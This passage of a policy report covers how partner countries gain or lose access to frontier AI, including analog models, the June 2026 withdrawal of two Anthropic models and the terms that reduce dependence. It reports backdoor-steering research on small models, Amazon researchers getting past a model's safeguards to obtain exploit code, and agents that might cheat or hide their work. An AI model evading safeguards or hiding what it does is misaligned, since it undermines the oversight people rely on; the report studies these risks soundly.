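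The project also serves Anthropic's business. In October the company moved Glasswing members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, where security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. The program brings Anthropic customers, but it also lets defenders apply without an invitation. Its value to a partner country depends on whether that country's hospitals, power companies and security agencies can qualify.

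### Small public stand-ins for large models

Finding flaws takes a strong model, but a weaker one might be enough for some research into how models go wrong. Britain's Alignment Project gives researchers computing power, but many methods also require access to a model's weights. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog model" distilled from it. Researchers anywhere could study the small model, and the developer could apply their findings to the large one.

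The analog model would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters, a similar design and the same training data. The developer would finish training it by distillation. The developer would have to publish it within one to three months of the large model's release, under a permissive licence and with enough documentation for others to repeat the process. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year and compulsory afterwards.

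The stand-in would have 5 to 50 billion parameters for a trillion-parameter model, and about 24 to 235 billion for GPT-5.5, using Li's estimate that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion. Researchers could run the smallest on a single 80 GB GPU, but the largest would need several GPUs even at 4-bit precision. Google's distilled Gemma models are the closest existing equivalent, but developers mostly use them to build products.

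Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter stand-in would cost $92,759:

| Step | Card-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distillation from the frontier model | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting for three years | – | $1,813 |

The training figure of 5,700 hours looks far too low if the small model has to use the same data as the large one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens requires 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which would take 500,000 hours on a modern card performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That would cost $1.5 million at $3 an hour, or roughly $6 million at the price of about $12 an hour that Upadhyay and colleagues use. Even the higher amount is well under 1% of Abecassis and colleagues' projection for a leading training run, so the expense wouldn't be a good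 reason for a developer to refuse, though there might be others.

### Do safety methods transfer from small models to large ones?

The proposal depends on safety methods continuing to work as models get bigger. The best evidence comes from an experiment led by Narmeen Oozeer, who also co-wrote the proposal. The researchers used a small Qwen model with a backdoor, which is hidden training that makes a model misbehave whenever it sees a certain trigger. They found a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model away from the bad behaviour when added to its internal activity. They then trained a small network to translate the small model's internal activity into a larger model's, and used it to convert the vector for the larger model.

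In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, the trigger caused misbehaviour almost every time without the converted vector and less than 5% of the time with it. This was within two percentage points of the results from vectors made directly for those models. Across seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), converted vectors usually performed within 5% to 10% of direct ones.

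In a second experiment, Andrew Lee and colleagues used a simpler mathematical translation to move vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The vectors had almost the same effect as ones made for the larger model. Each experiment cost less than $80 in computing, so a university in almost any country could repeat them.

But the larger models in these experiments had at most about eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones. Under the proposal, a frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many as its stand-in. The translation also requires access to the large model's internal activity, which only the developer can provide if the model is closed. Outside researchers could develop a method on the stand-in, but they would depend on the developer to try it on the real model and report honestly whether it worked.

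Upadhyay and colleagues overstate some of their evidence. They write that labels from a small GPT-2 model were enough to recover over 90% of GPT-4's performance on three named benchmarks, citing *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Collin Burns and colleagues. Burns and colleagues reported a more modest result, and on different tasks: language classification, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. With an extra training step that encouraged GPT-4 to rely on its own confident answers, they got close to the level of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on the language tasks. The method worked poorly for predicting preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

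The OpenAI paper tests whether a weak model can usefully train a strong one, not whether a fault that researchers find in a small model also exists in a large one. The proposal's claim that distillation loses less than 2% of a model's ability is also hard to accept, because distilled models kept only about 60% of the original's reasoning score in von Rad and colleagues' tests.

This loss matters most for agents. A model must be able to carry out a long task before it can cheat on it or hide what it is doing. Even the larger student in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment completed fewer than half as many software repairs as its teacher, so some kinds of bad behaviour might never appear in a stand-in. The stand-in could also have faults the original lacks, since distillation often weakens refusals. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may emerge only at frontier scale, and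 that research on transfer is at an early stage.

Analog models seem most useful for studying what they share with the frontier model, such as the effects of the training data or a backdoor hidden in it. A clean result on an analog model would be weak evidence that the frontier agent is safe. The proposal can therefore complement testing of the frontier model but can't replace it, and a partner country shouldn't accept an analog model instead of access to the frontier model for its AI security institute.

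Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are published. If safety methods transfer from small models to large ones, attacks probably do too, so the more closely a small model resembles the original, the more it would help someone trying to bypass the original's safeguards. The proposal includes delays, security checks and output filters, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

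Its defenders can reasonably reply that a stand-in with 8 billion parameters would be much less capable than the large open-weight models people can already download, so removing its refusals would add little danger. This argument is weaker for a stand-in near the top of the size range, and it doesn't address attacks that transfer. A developer could reduce the risk from such attacks by letting a few trusted institutes attack the stand-in and fixing what they find before publishing it.

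### Access in return for safety commitments

Developers and their home governments could also trade access for safety commitments, an approach called "strategic benefit-sharing". The argument is that safety rules cost a country money and slow its AI development, while accidents and misuse can harm people everywhere. A country might accept such rules if it received enough in return. The United States could offer monitored access to its best models, money, or help with cyber defence. Other governments could agree to regulate their own developers and keep dangerous models from spreading. If fewer countries felt they had to race to develop AI, the leading developers might also have more time for safety work.

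The United States would have to match its offer to its request. API access might persuade a country to adopt testing rules, and the United States could withdraw that access if the country broke them. But a country that permanently gave up its own frontier programme would probably want something more lasting in return, such as weights or a vote on how developers use the most powerful models. The United States might not agree, because either would give the country real power as well as benefits.

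*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched an early version of the idea, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" in which an international partnership of governments and companies would bring advanced AI to countries without it. The paper suggested, more speculatively, that access could encourage countries to join a system of safety rules. It also noted that the same general-purpose model might help with both medicine and weapons, which could prevent the Collaborative from sharing its best systems widely.

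*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a more detailed bargain. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. The United States, its allies and leading companies would also train frontier models together in a US-led partnership.

Allies would contribute money, researchers, energy and their part of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands' chip-making machines and Taiwan's factories. In return, their citizens could use the resulting models through an API, or the partnership could send weights to licensed organisations in each country. These organisations could adapt the models and offer them locally, while inspectors checked that nobody copied the weights or trained the models to do dangerous things. Belfield expects the United States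 to keep the computers on its territory and make the final decisions. Allies would mainly have the right to be heard and to leave.

Belfield compares this partnership with purely private and purely national projects on seven qualities, using judgement rather than measurement. The partnership ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and avoiding misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The argument about misuse is persuasive, because a leader would find it harder to start a secret training run or use a model against the public if several governments were watching. The low ranking for feasibility also seems right, because companies would have to give up much of their independence and the American government would have to share a technology it now treats as a strategic asset.

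An alliance that excludes China could also speed up the race it is meant to slow. Belfield accepts that rivals might feel threatened, but replies that a large lead would let the alliance take its time over safety. A joint project could also show rivals some of its risk assessments, and couldn't easily hide a major training run from its own members. But Belfield's reply assumes that chip controls would keep China well behind. If the lead is small, both sides have reason to hurry, and the doubts raised in Lawfare about those controls are a serious challenge to that assumption.

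The UAE's promises about China and investment, and Qatar's about security, show that Washington can win commitments in return for chips. The security rules may make AI safer by helping to keep model weights and computing power out of the wrong hands. But neither country is known to have promised to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Most partner countries also have little to give up. Chile has no frontier developer, so promising to regulate frontier training would require it to give up almost nothing and would reduce little risk. Commitments would matter most from countries that can train such models themselves, above all China, which Belfield leaves outside the partnership. Rewarding restraint might even encourage some countries to start a frontier programme so that they have something to trade. For countries that can't train frontier models, the most useful commitments would probably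 be to secure data centres, check customers and report incidents.

### The warning from Atoms for Peace

Nuclear technology has been shared under such a bargain. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would store it and share it for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 but never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. Instead, under the programme known as Atoms for Peace, the United States gave reactors, fuel and training directly to countries that promised to use them peacefully. Other suppliers made similar deals.

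Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water needed to run it. India promised to use both peacefully. The help also gave India skills that were useful for building a bomb, and in 1974 India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear explosion. India called the test peaceful, and the original agreements were too vague to clearly rule out a "peaceful" explosion.

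In the programme's defence, it helped create the international inspection system, and most countries that received civilian nuclear help never built a bomb. If the United States had refused to help, some of these countries would have turned to the Soviet Union, much as a country without access to American AI can now download a Chinese model. A supplier can at least attach conditions to its help.

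AI weights would be harder to control than nuclear fuel. Belfield compares sending weights to licensed organisations with sending uranium fuel to power stations under inspection. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A country could also distil a shared model into a new one of its own, which an inventory of the original would not reveal.

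API access is closer to Eisenhower's original plan, because the supplier keeps the dangerous material and other countries only draw on it. The supplier can see how they use the model and can stop the service if they break their promises, but it can also do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

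## How dependent do partner countries become?

In June 2026 a US government order took two of Anthropic's models offline in a single evening, and the public waited almost three weeks to get one of them back. A cut-off like that is the most dramatic risk of dependence, but a partner country is more likely to face slower ones, such as a price rise it can't refuse or a system it can't easily move to another provider.

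### Five forms of dependence

A government depends on a supplier when losing that supplier, or accepting worse terms from it, would hurt and the government has no quick replacement. Partner countries can become dependent in five ways:

- Someone abroad can cut off their access.
- The supplier can raise its prices.
- Their systems and staff can become hard to move to another product.
- Their data, and the power to oversee how a company handles it, can end up in another country.
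- The model carries its maker's values, meaning the maker's choices about what it should answer, refuse or emphasise.

The table shows which offers create which forms.

| Offer | Cut-off | Higher prices | Hard to move | Data and oversight abroad | Maker's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, API access and API credits | Possible within hours | Likely when credits or discounts end | More so with every service built on them | Usually | Yes, and the maker can change them at any time |
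| Weights on the country's own machines | Not for the copy it holds | Only for hardware and power | Somewhat | No | Yes, but local engineers can change some |
| Data centres with American chips | Washington can refuse more chips | For new chips and repairs | The building stays, but its customers can change | Data at home, with US rules on who uses the chips | None from the building itself |
| Training and borrowed engineers | Engineers can leave, but skills stay | Little | If the skills concern one product | The company learns how the ministry works | Little |

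The difficulty of switching models is probably the most important form of dependence, because it makes the other forms worse. A ministry that can change models in a day has little to fear from a price rise or a cut-off, but one that has trained thousands of staff on a single product may have to accept terms it dislikes.

Prices are less worrying for a ministry whose needs stay the same. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A ministry that always wants the newest model won't save as much. Gomes also argues that lower prices still leave governments dependent in another way, because a government that uses a model through an API sends its data through a foreign company.

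Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, one of the two models in the June case, so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards. The reason is sensible, but a health ministry that sent patient records to Fable 5 would be leaving them for a month with a company that has to obey American law.

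Owning a model's weights solves the data problem but only part of the values problem. The think tank ORF Middle East (2026) points out that companies that publish weights usually keep their training data and methods secret. A government can change how such a model behaves, but it can't easily find a bias or backdoor that the maker left in it.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted Project Glasswing partners for defending software.

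On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models anywhere in the world, including foreign persons in the United States and its own foreign employees.

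Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them.

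The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. Buying the same model from two cloud companies would not have protected them.

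The public evidence for such an abrupt order is thin. When Anthropic tested the flaws in Amazon's report, less capable models could also find them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the administration complained that the company hadn't responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

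On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic describes the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 as American, while Fable 5 remained restricted.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

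When Fable returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Foreign governments appear to have had no part in these terms, although the terms affect what their citizens can use.

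### What users abroad lost

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give the fullest analysis of the episode in *Sovereign by necessity*. They describe businesses that had built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task without warning, usually with no claim under their contracts. They also argue that a country can lose a model it needs for defence while attackers carry on using open-weight models or false accounts.

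The practical damage was probably limited. Users lost Fable 5 for about 19 days, but they had only had it for three, too little time for most ministries to come to rely on it. Anthropic's older models kept working. Mythos 5 was a greater loss for cyber defenders, because no general-purpose model offered the same abilities. Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that after 1 July India had Fable 5 again but still couldn't use Mythos 5, which was available only to the original Glasswing participants.

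A later withdrawal could be worse for partner countries. A ministry that had used a model for two years would have far more to repair. And if Anthropic could check nationality reliably, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign nationals. American customers would then have no reason to complain, and the US government would face less pressure at home to reverse its decision.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments now know Washington can withdraw a running model by administrative order, that it can do so without published criteria or an exception for allies, and that other companies are likely to face the same treatment. Such a withdrawal was new in law as well as in practice. Lawfare notes that the United States had applied export controls to chips but never to an AI model (the 2025 rule on weights never took effect), and that American officials hadn't generally treated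 foreign use of an online service as an export.

### How governments reacted

The order overshadowed the G7 summit in Évian the following week. French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He pleaded with the United States not to keep its best AI to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they abruptly switched off access. France would also spend more on its own AI industry as insurance. Macron also explored a way for "trusted partners" to regain access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

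Other European politicians drew the same lesson in stronger terms. Fortune (2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. Much of the attention went to Mistral, which was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion, about a third of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that European governments disagreed widely on how much they would pay to become less dependent.

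India asked Washington for assurances about access to AI. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, said at a summit in Washington that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" in a technology India is supposed to build on. He came away with an understanding that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI* (2026). The American official Jacob Helberg was more guarded, describing a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models.

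The assurance had some value, since India regained access to Fable 5 within days, along with everyone else. But it depends on who counts as a trusted partner, and India's continued wait for Mythos 5 suggests that the label doesn't guarantee access to every model. Indian officials responded by placing more emphasis on the ability to evaluate and run AI systems in India, and by arguing for faster work on Indian models.

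Many Americans objected too, mostly because they thought the order would hurt the United States. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concludes in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind the AI exports programme is "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government". Kerry makes a similar argument in the Brookings Institution's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects customers in Europe and Asia to look to less erratic suppliers, including Chinese ones.

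The US government evidently understands the danger when it is the customer. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told US national security agencies to use several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that, a week later, Washington made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum was meant to stop any supplier from doing to the United States.

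### Who gets the next model?

Woodward and Rogoyski address the objection that June was an aberration, since access returned within weeks. They reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. Later events partly support this. The White House has continued to influence who gets the strongest models, but mainly by delaying or rationing new ones rather than taking away models that people already use.

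In the spring, the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to expand access to the earlier Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power, according to ORF Middle East. Anthropic did expand the project in June. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament in May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and shouldn't assume it would always get early access to new models.

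In late June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it in stages. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, warned against departing from a strategy of encouraging innovation. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

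The White House completed its AI framework in August, but the framework remains secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". In September, the administration's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access, was confusing even American firms that wanted to join, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. It is also unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). A partner country therefore can't read the rules that may determine what its developer can deliver.

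Even Britain, which has some of the best-established testing arrangements, found its access uncertain. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before the UK institute tested them, "because they're American companies". The administration reversed itself about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph report carried by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's long relationship with the developers didn't prevent the interruption, though it may have helped to end it.

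Woodward and Rogoyski had already concluded in August that Britain's remaining exposure was mainly diplomatic. The country has a strong testing institute and is expanding its public computing twentyfold by 2030. But Isambard-AI, its leading AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can run and evaluate models developed elsewhere, but only the US government can promise continued access to American ones.

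### Power at the hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that most traffic in global economic networks passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure. Iran still had its own banks, but they found it much harder to do business abroad.

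Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits the same pattern. The 50 top-ranked models all come from the United States and China, which also have most of the computing power. They say the June order closed a chokepoint. They also include in the theory the idea that coercion tends to drive customers away.

The chokepoint argument fits AI well, though it fits chips better than models. SWIFT is useful because nearly every other bank is on it, so a rival system is worth little until many banks join. A language model doesn't need other users in the same way. A ministry can move to Mistral or Qwen even if no other ministry does, which makes a model a weaker chokepoint than a payment network. A country that loses access to Nvidia's best chips, however, has few good alternatives.

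Coercion also normally involves a demand, but Washington demanded nothing from France or India in June. They lost access as a side effect of a dispute between the US government and an American company. The UAE's case is a better example of bargaining from a hub, because the UAE agreed to limit its AI ties with China in return for chips. For most partner countries, carelessness in Washington may be a greater risk than deliberate pressure, and good relations offer less protection against carelessness.

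There is less evidence for the panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for a month and has promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. This could reveal something about foreign users, but nothing published shows that Washington has used a frontier developer to read a partner government's requests.

Partner governments haven't hurried to leave these arrangements. After the June withdrawal, Singapore signed with Anthropic, and Chile and Abu Dhabi signed with OpenAI. France and India are spending on alternatives while still asking for American models. Most governments seem to consider the risk real but worth taking.

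### Would a Galileo for AI work?

Allies have built their own version of an American technology before. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars, and argue that the possibility of losing GPS was enough to justify it, because no promise of continued access could be fully credible.

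The comparison explains the politics of 2026 well. Macron's "insurance" argument is the one Europeans made for Galileo. The June order gave Europeans a better example than GPS had, because they had only feared losing the full GPS service, while users everywhere lost Fable 5.

Galileo is a poor guide to what Europe should build, though. The European Union approved its development in 2002, and the first services began in 2016. That delay was tolerable because satellite navigation changed slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has been growing 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year. They expect growth to slow, but if it continued at that rate, a state that took four years to train its first frontier model would pay 33 to 150 times today's cost.

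Galileo was also cheaper to share than an AI model and easier to use as a backup. Once the satellites are in orbit, serving another million users costs almost nothing, while a model needs computing power for every answer. Modern phones combine signals from several satellite systems without their owners noticing, but a ministry that changes models has to test its applications again and possibly retrain its staff.

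The comparison with GPS is less clear because the American state owns GPS, while private companies own the leading AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes promises of access less credible, since the companies also answer to shareholders and creditors. But private suppliers have a reason to fight for foreign customers, as Anthropic did in June, and there is more than one supplier.

A more realistic equivalent of Galileo would be an independent model a year or two behind the frontier. Better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, so in two years, matching today's best model should take about an eighth of the computing power it takes now. A group of British companies is already training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI. Such a model could keep ordinary public services running during a cut-off, but it wouldn't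 replace the newest systems for tasks where a small lead matters, such as defending networks against attack.

### The case for accepting dependence

Supporters of partnerships can point out that all trade creates dependence. Even the United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips. Attempts to become independent often just move the dependence elsewhere. For example, a country that leaves an American cloud for its own data centre may still fill it with American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

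Countries have good reason not to try to own everything, but a rented model is a riskier import than most because they can't stockpile answers from an API. By contrast, a country can store gas for the winter, and a machine it has bought keeps working after its maker stops selling.

Suppliers also depend on their customers. Frontier developers have borrowed and spent heavily, and a growing share of their revenue comes from outside the United States. Some also need foreign sites and electricity. A company that abandoned some foreign customers would frighten the others. Commercial pressure may help explain why the June restrictions ended so soon.

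But the Commerce Department made the decision in June, and Anthropic and its customers bore most of the immediate commercial cost. A developer's need for revenue therefore protects partner countries better against the developer than against the developer's government. It also protects some countries more than others, since the UAE has far more to offer a developer than Rwanda does.

The most persuasive argument for accepting dependence is that going without frontier AI may harm a country more than relying on it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country cut off from advanced models loses productivity and cyber defence. A country that refuses such models to stay independent accepts the same losses permanently.

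Suppose a frontier model saves a ministry $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, compared with the best model it could run itself, after accounting for the cost of each. If the ministry lost access for 19 days every year, it would still save $3.46 million, so relying on the frontier model would be worthwhile unless the cut-offs caused more than $3.46 million of disruption a year. That seems very unlikely for a team that drafts letters. For a hospital system or a power grid, a single day without the model could cost more than that, particularly during a crisis.

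How much disruption this causes depends on whether the ministry can switch to something else. The Tony Blair Institute, in another report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, argues that most countries will fall behind by failing to use the AI already available, not by failing to build their own. That seems right for ordinary administration, where better services justify some dependence as long as the ministry can still do its work without the supplier.

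### How good is the open-weight fallback?

The usual alternative to an American model is a Chinese one with published weights. ORF Middle East argues that such models are already good enough for most business work. When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, it charged about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7. American government testers judged that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, a gap that matters little for office tasks such as summarising correspondence.

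Cyber defence is different. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a new Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
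|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model on the V8 test, scoring 32% compared with 24% for the previous leader. It also completed one network attack, which no open-weight model had done before. Both sides have released stronger models since July, so the exact gap will have changed.

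The figures may overstate what partner countries miss out on. The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards, but a foreign ministry would normally get those models with the safeguards on. Fable 5 passes many cybersecurity requests to an older model, so a defender without access to Mythos 5 might get more help from Kimi K3 than the table suggests. Anthropic and the US government trust only a few organisations with Mythos 5, and the main gap is between those organisations and everyone else.

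Chinese weights bring risks of their own. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing future versions. It has already intervened in AI business across borders, ordering Meta in April 2026 to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup that had moved from Beijing to Singapore.

Washington may also object to reliance on Chinese models. ORF Middle East expects countries that rely heavily on them to face growing scrutiny from American trade and security agencies. For now, the White House framework does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But in July there were reports that the administration was considering limits on Chinese open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that both a country's American supplier and its Chinese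 fallback could then be subject to decisions in Washington.

A large open-weight model also needs a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $1.7 million a year. Most national governments could afford that, but a small ministry might not be able to. If the chips are in a foreign company's data centre, the government has the weights but still depends on that company to run the model.

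Dependence is greatest where the work is most sensitive. A ministry that loses access to its American chatbot can switch to DeepSeek or Kimi and accept somewhat lower quality, but a national cyber agency that loses access to Mythos has no equally good open-weight replacement. The capabilities that make Mythos valuable to the agency are also the ones the US government is most likely to restrict.

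## Which terms reduce dependence?

Of the protections against these risks, better contract wording costs little more than lawyers' time, while a share in a frontier model costs billions of dollars. But contracts mainly constrain the developer. If the developer's government orders a cut-off, the country needs a system that keeps running without the developer or that government.

### What to ask for in the contract

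In *Import Imperatives*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht warns against relying on developers' standard terms. Young companies still change their prices and products often, and an ordinary API customer has little power to negotiate how the developer handles sensitive data. A government is usually a large enough customer to ask for better terms.

| Term | What it protects against | What it costs | Where it fails |
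|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before withdrawal | The developer retiring a model at short notice | Little | Legal orders that take effect at once |
| A right to keep running a given version | Sudden changes in answers or refusals | A fee for reserved machines | The version falls behind newer ones |
| Return and deletion of data | Records staying with a former supplier | Staff time | Deletion is hard to check |
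| A price limit | Rises after credits or discounts end | Perhaps a higher starting price | Use can grow, and new models may not count |
| Portability | High costs of moving to another supplier | Engineering work from the start | Staff habits don't move with the data |

The right to keep a model version matters because a new model may refuse requests that the old one answered, or fill in a form differently. A customer with this right could have moved its services at its own pace when Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash. The right is worth paying for only where an unexpected change would do real harm.

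A price limit gives only partial protection because the bill also depends on usage. If a contract caps price rises at 10% but a ministry moves to agents that use ten times as many tokens, its bill can still rise elevenfold.

For portability, the ministry should keep its prompts, test questions and fine-tuning examples in a form that another company's model can use. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, also suggest escrow, in which a third party holds software and releases it if the supplier fails. Escrow helps only if the software can run without the supplier, so it can help with fine-tuned weights for an open-weight model but not with a connection to Claude.

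None of these terms can override an order from the developer's government. A contract binds only its signatories, and a company that breaks export controls faces penalties regardless of what it promised a customer. If Anthropic had owed a foreign ministry 90 days' notice in June 2026, it would have had to break that promise the same evening. Contracts also commonly excuse a company from doing what the law forbids, so the ministry might not have been able to claim damages. Woodward and Rogoyski note that organisations' plans for supplier trouble hadn't covered this risk, because the supplier hadn't failed and couldn't fix the problem.

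A developer can still promise to take steps that remain legal during a cut-off, such as notifying the customer within hours, refunding unused payments and sending requests to an older model that the order doesn't cover. Anthropic's older models kept working in June, so switching to them would have spared many customers a complete stop. The June order also required a licence instead of banning exports outright, so a developer could promise to apply for one immediately on the ministry's behalf.

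### Promises between governments

Only the US government can make commitments about how it will use its own powers. A month before the withdrawal, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Observer Research Foundation proposed the India–US access corridor, in a piece that ORF America republished. The two governments would agree on the assurances India must give, and American companies could then legally share their best models with Indian users. Many treaty allies already have procedures for receiving controlled technology, but India doesn't. It got export waivers for jet engines and drones only after a strong push from the White House.

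Chaudhuri bases the argument to Washington on India's market. Microsoft and Google had invested more than $30 billion there in eight months, and New Delhi could make business harder for American companies if Indians couldn't use their best models. India's alternatives were weaker. Chaudhuri estimated that comparable Chinese models were 7 to 18 months behind, and thought it close to reckless to run proprietary Chinese models in sensitive systems while India and China dispute their border. Both sides have good reasons to want a deal, but Chaudhuri doesn't say how much notice Washington would have to give or who would settle a dispute.

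India got a verbal assurance in June, but within days Indian government sources said that the US was still working through its approvals and wanted some restrictions first, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). In November India joined the US-led San Francisco Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes its aims as cooperation on AI infrastructure, supply chains and technology security. Such cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models.

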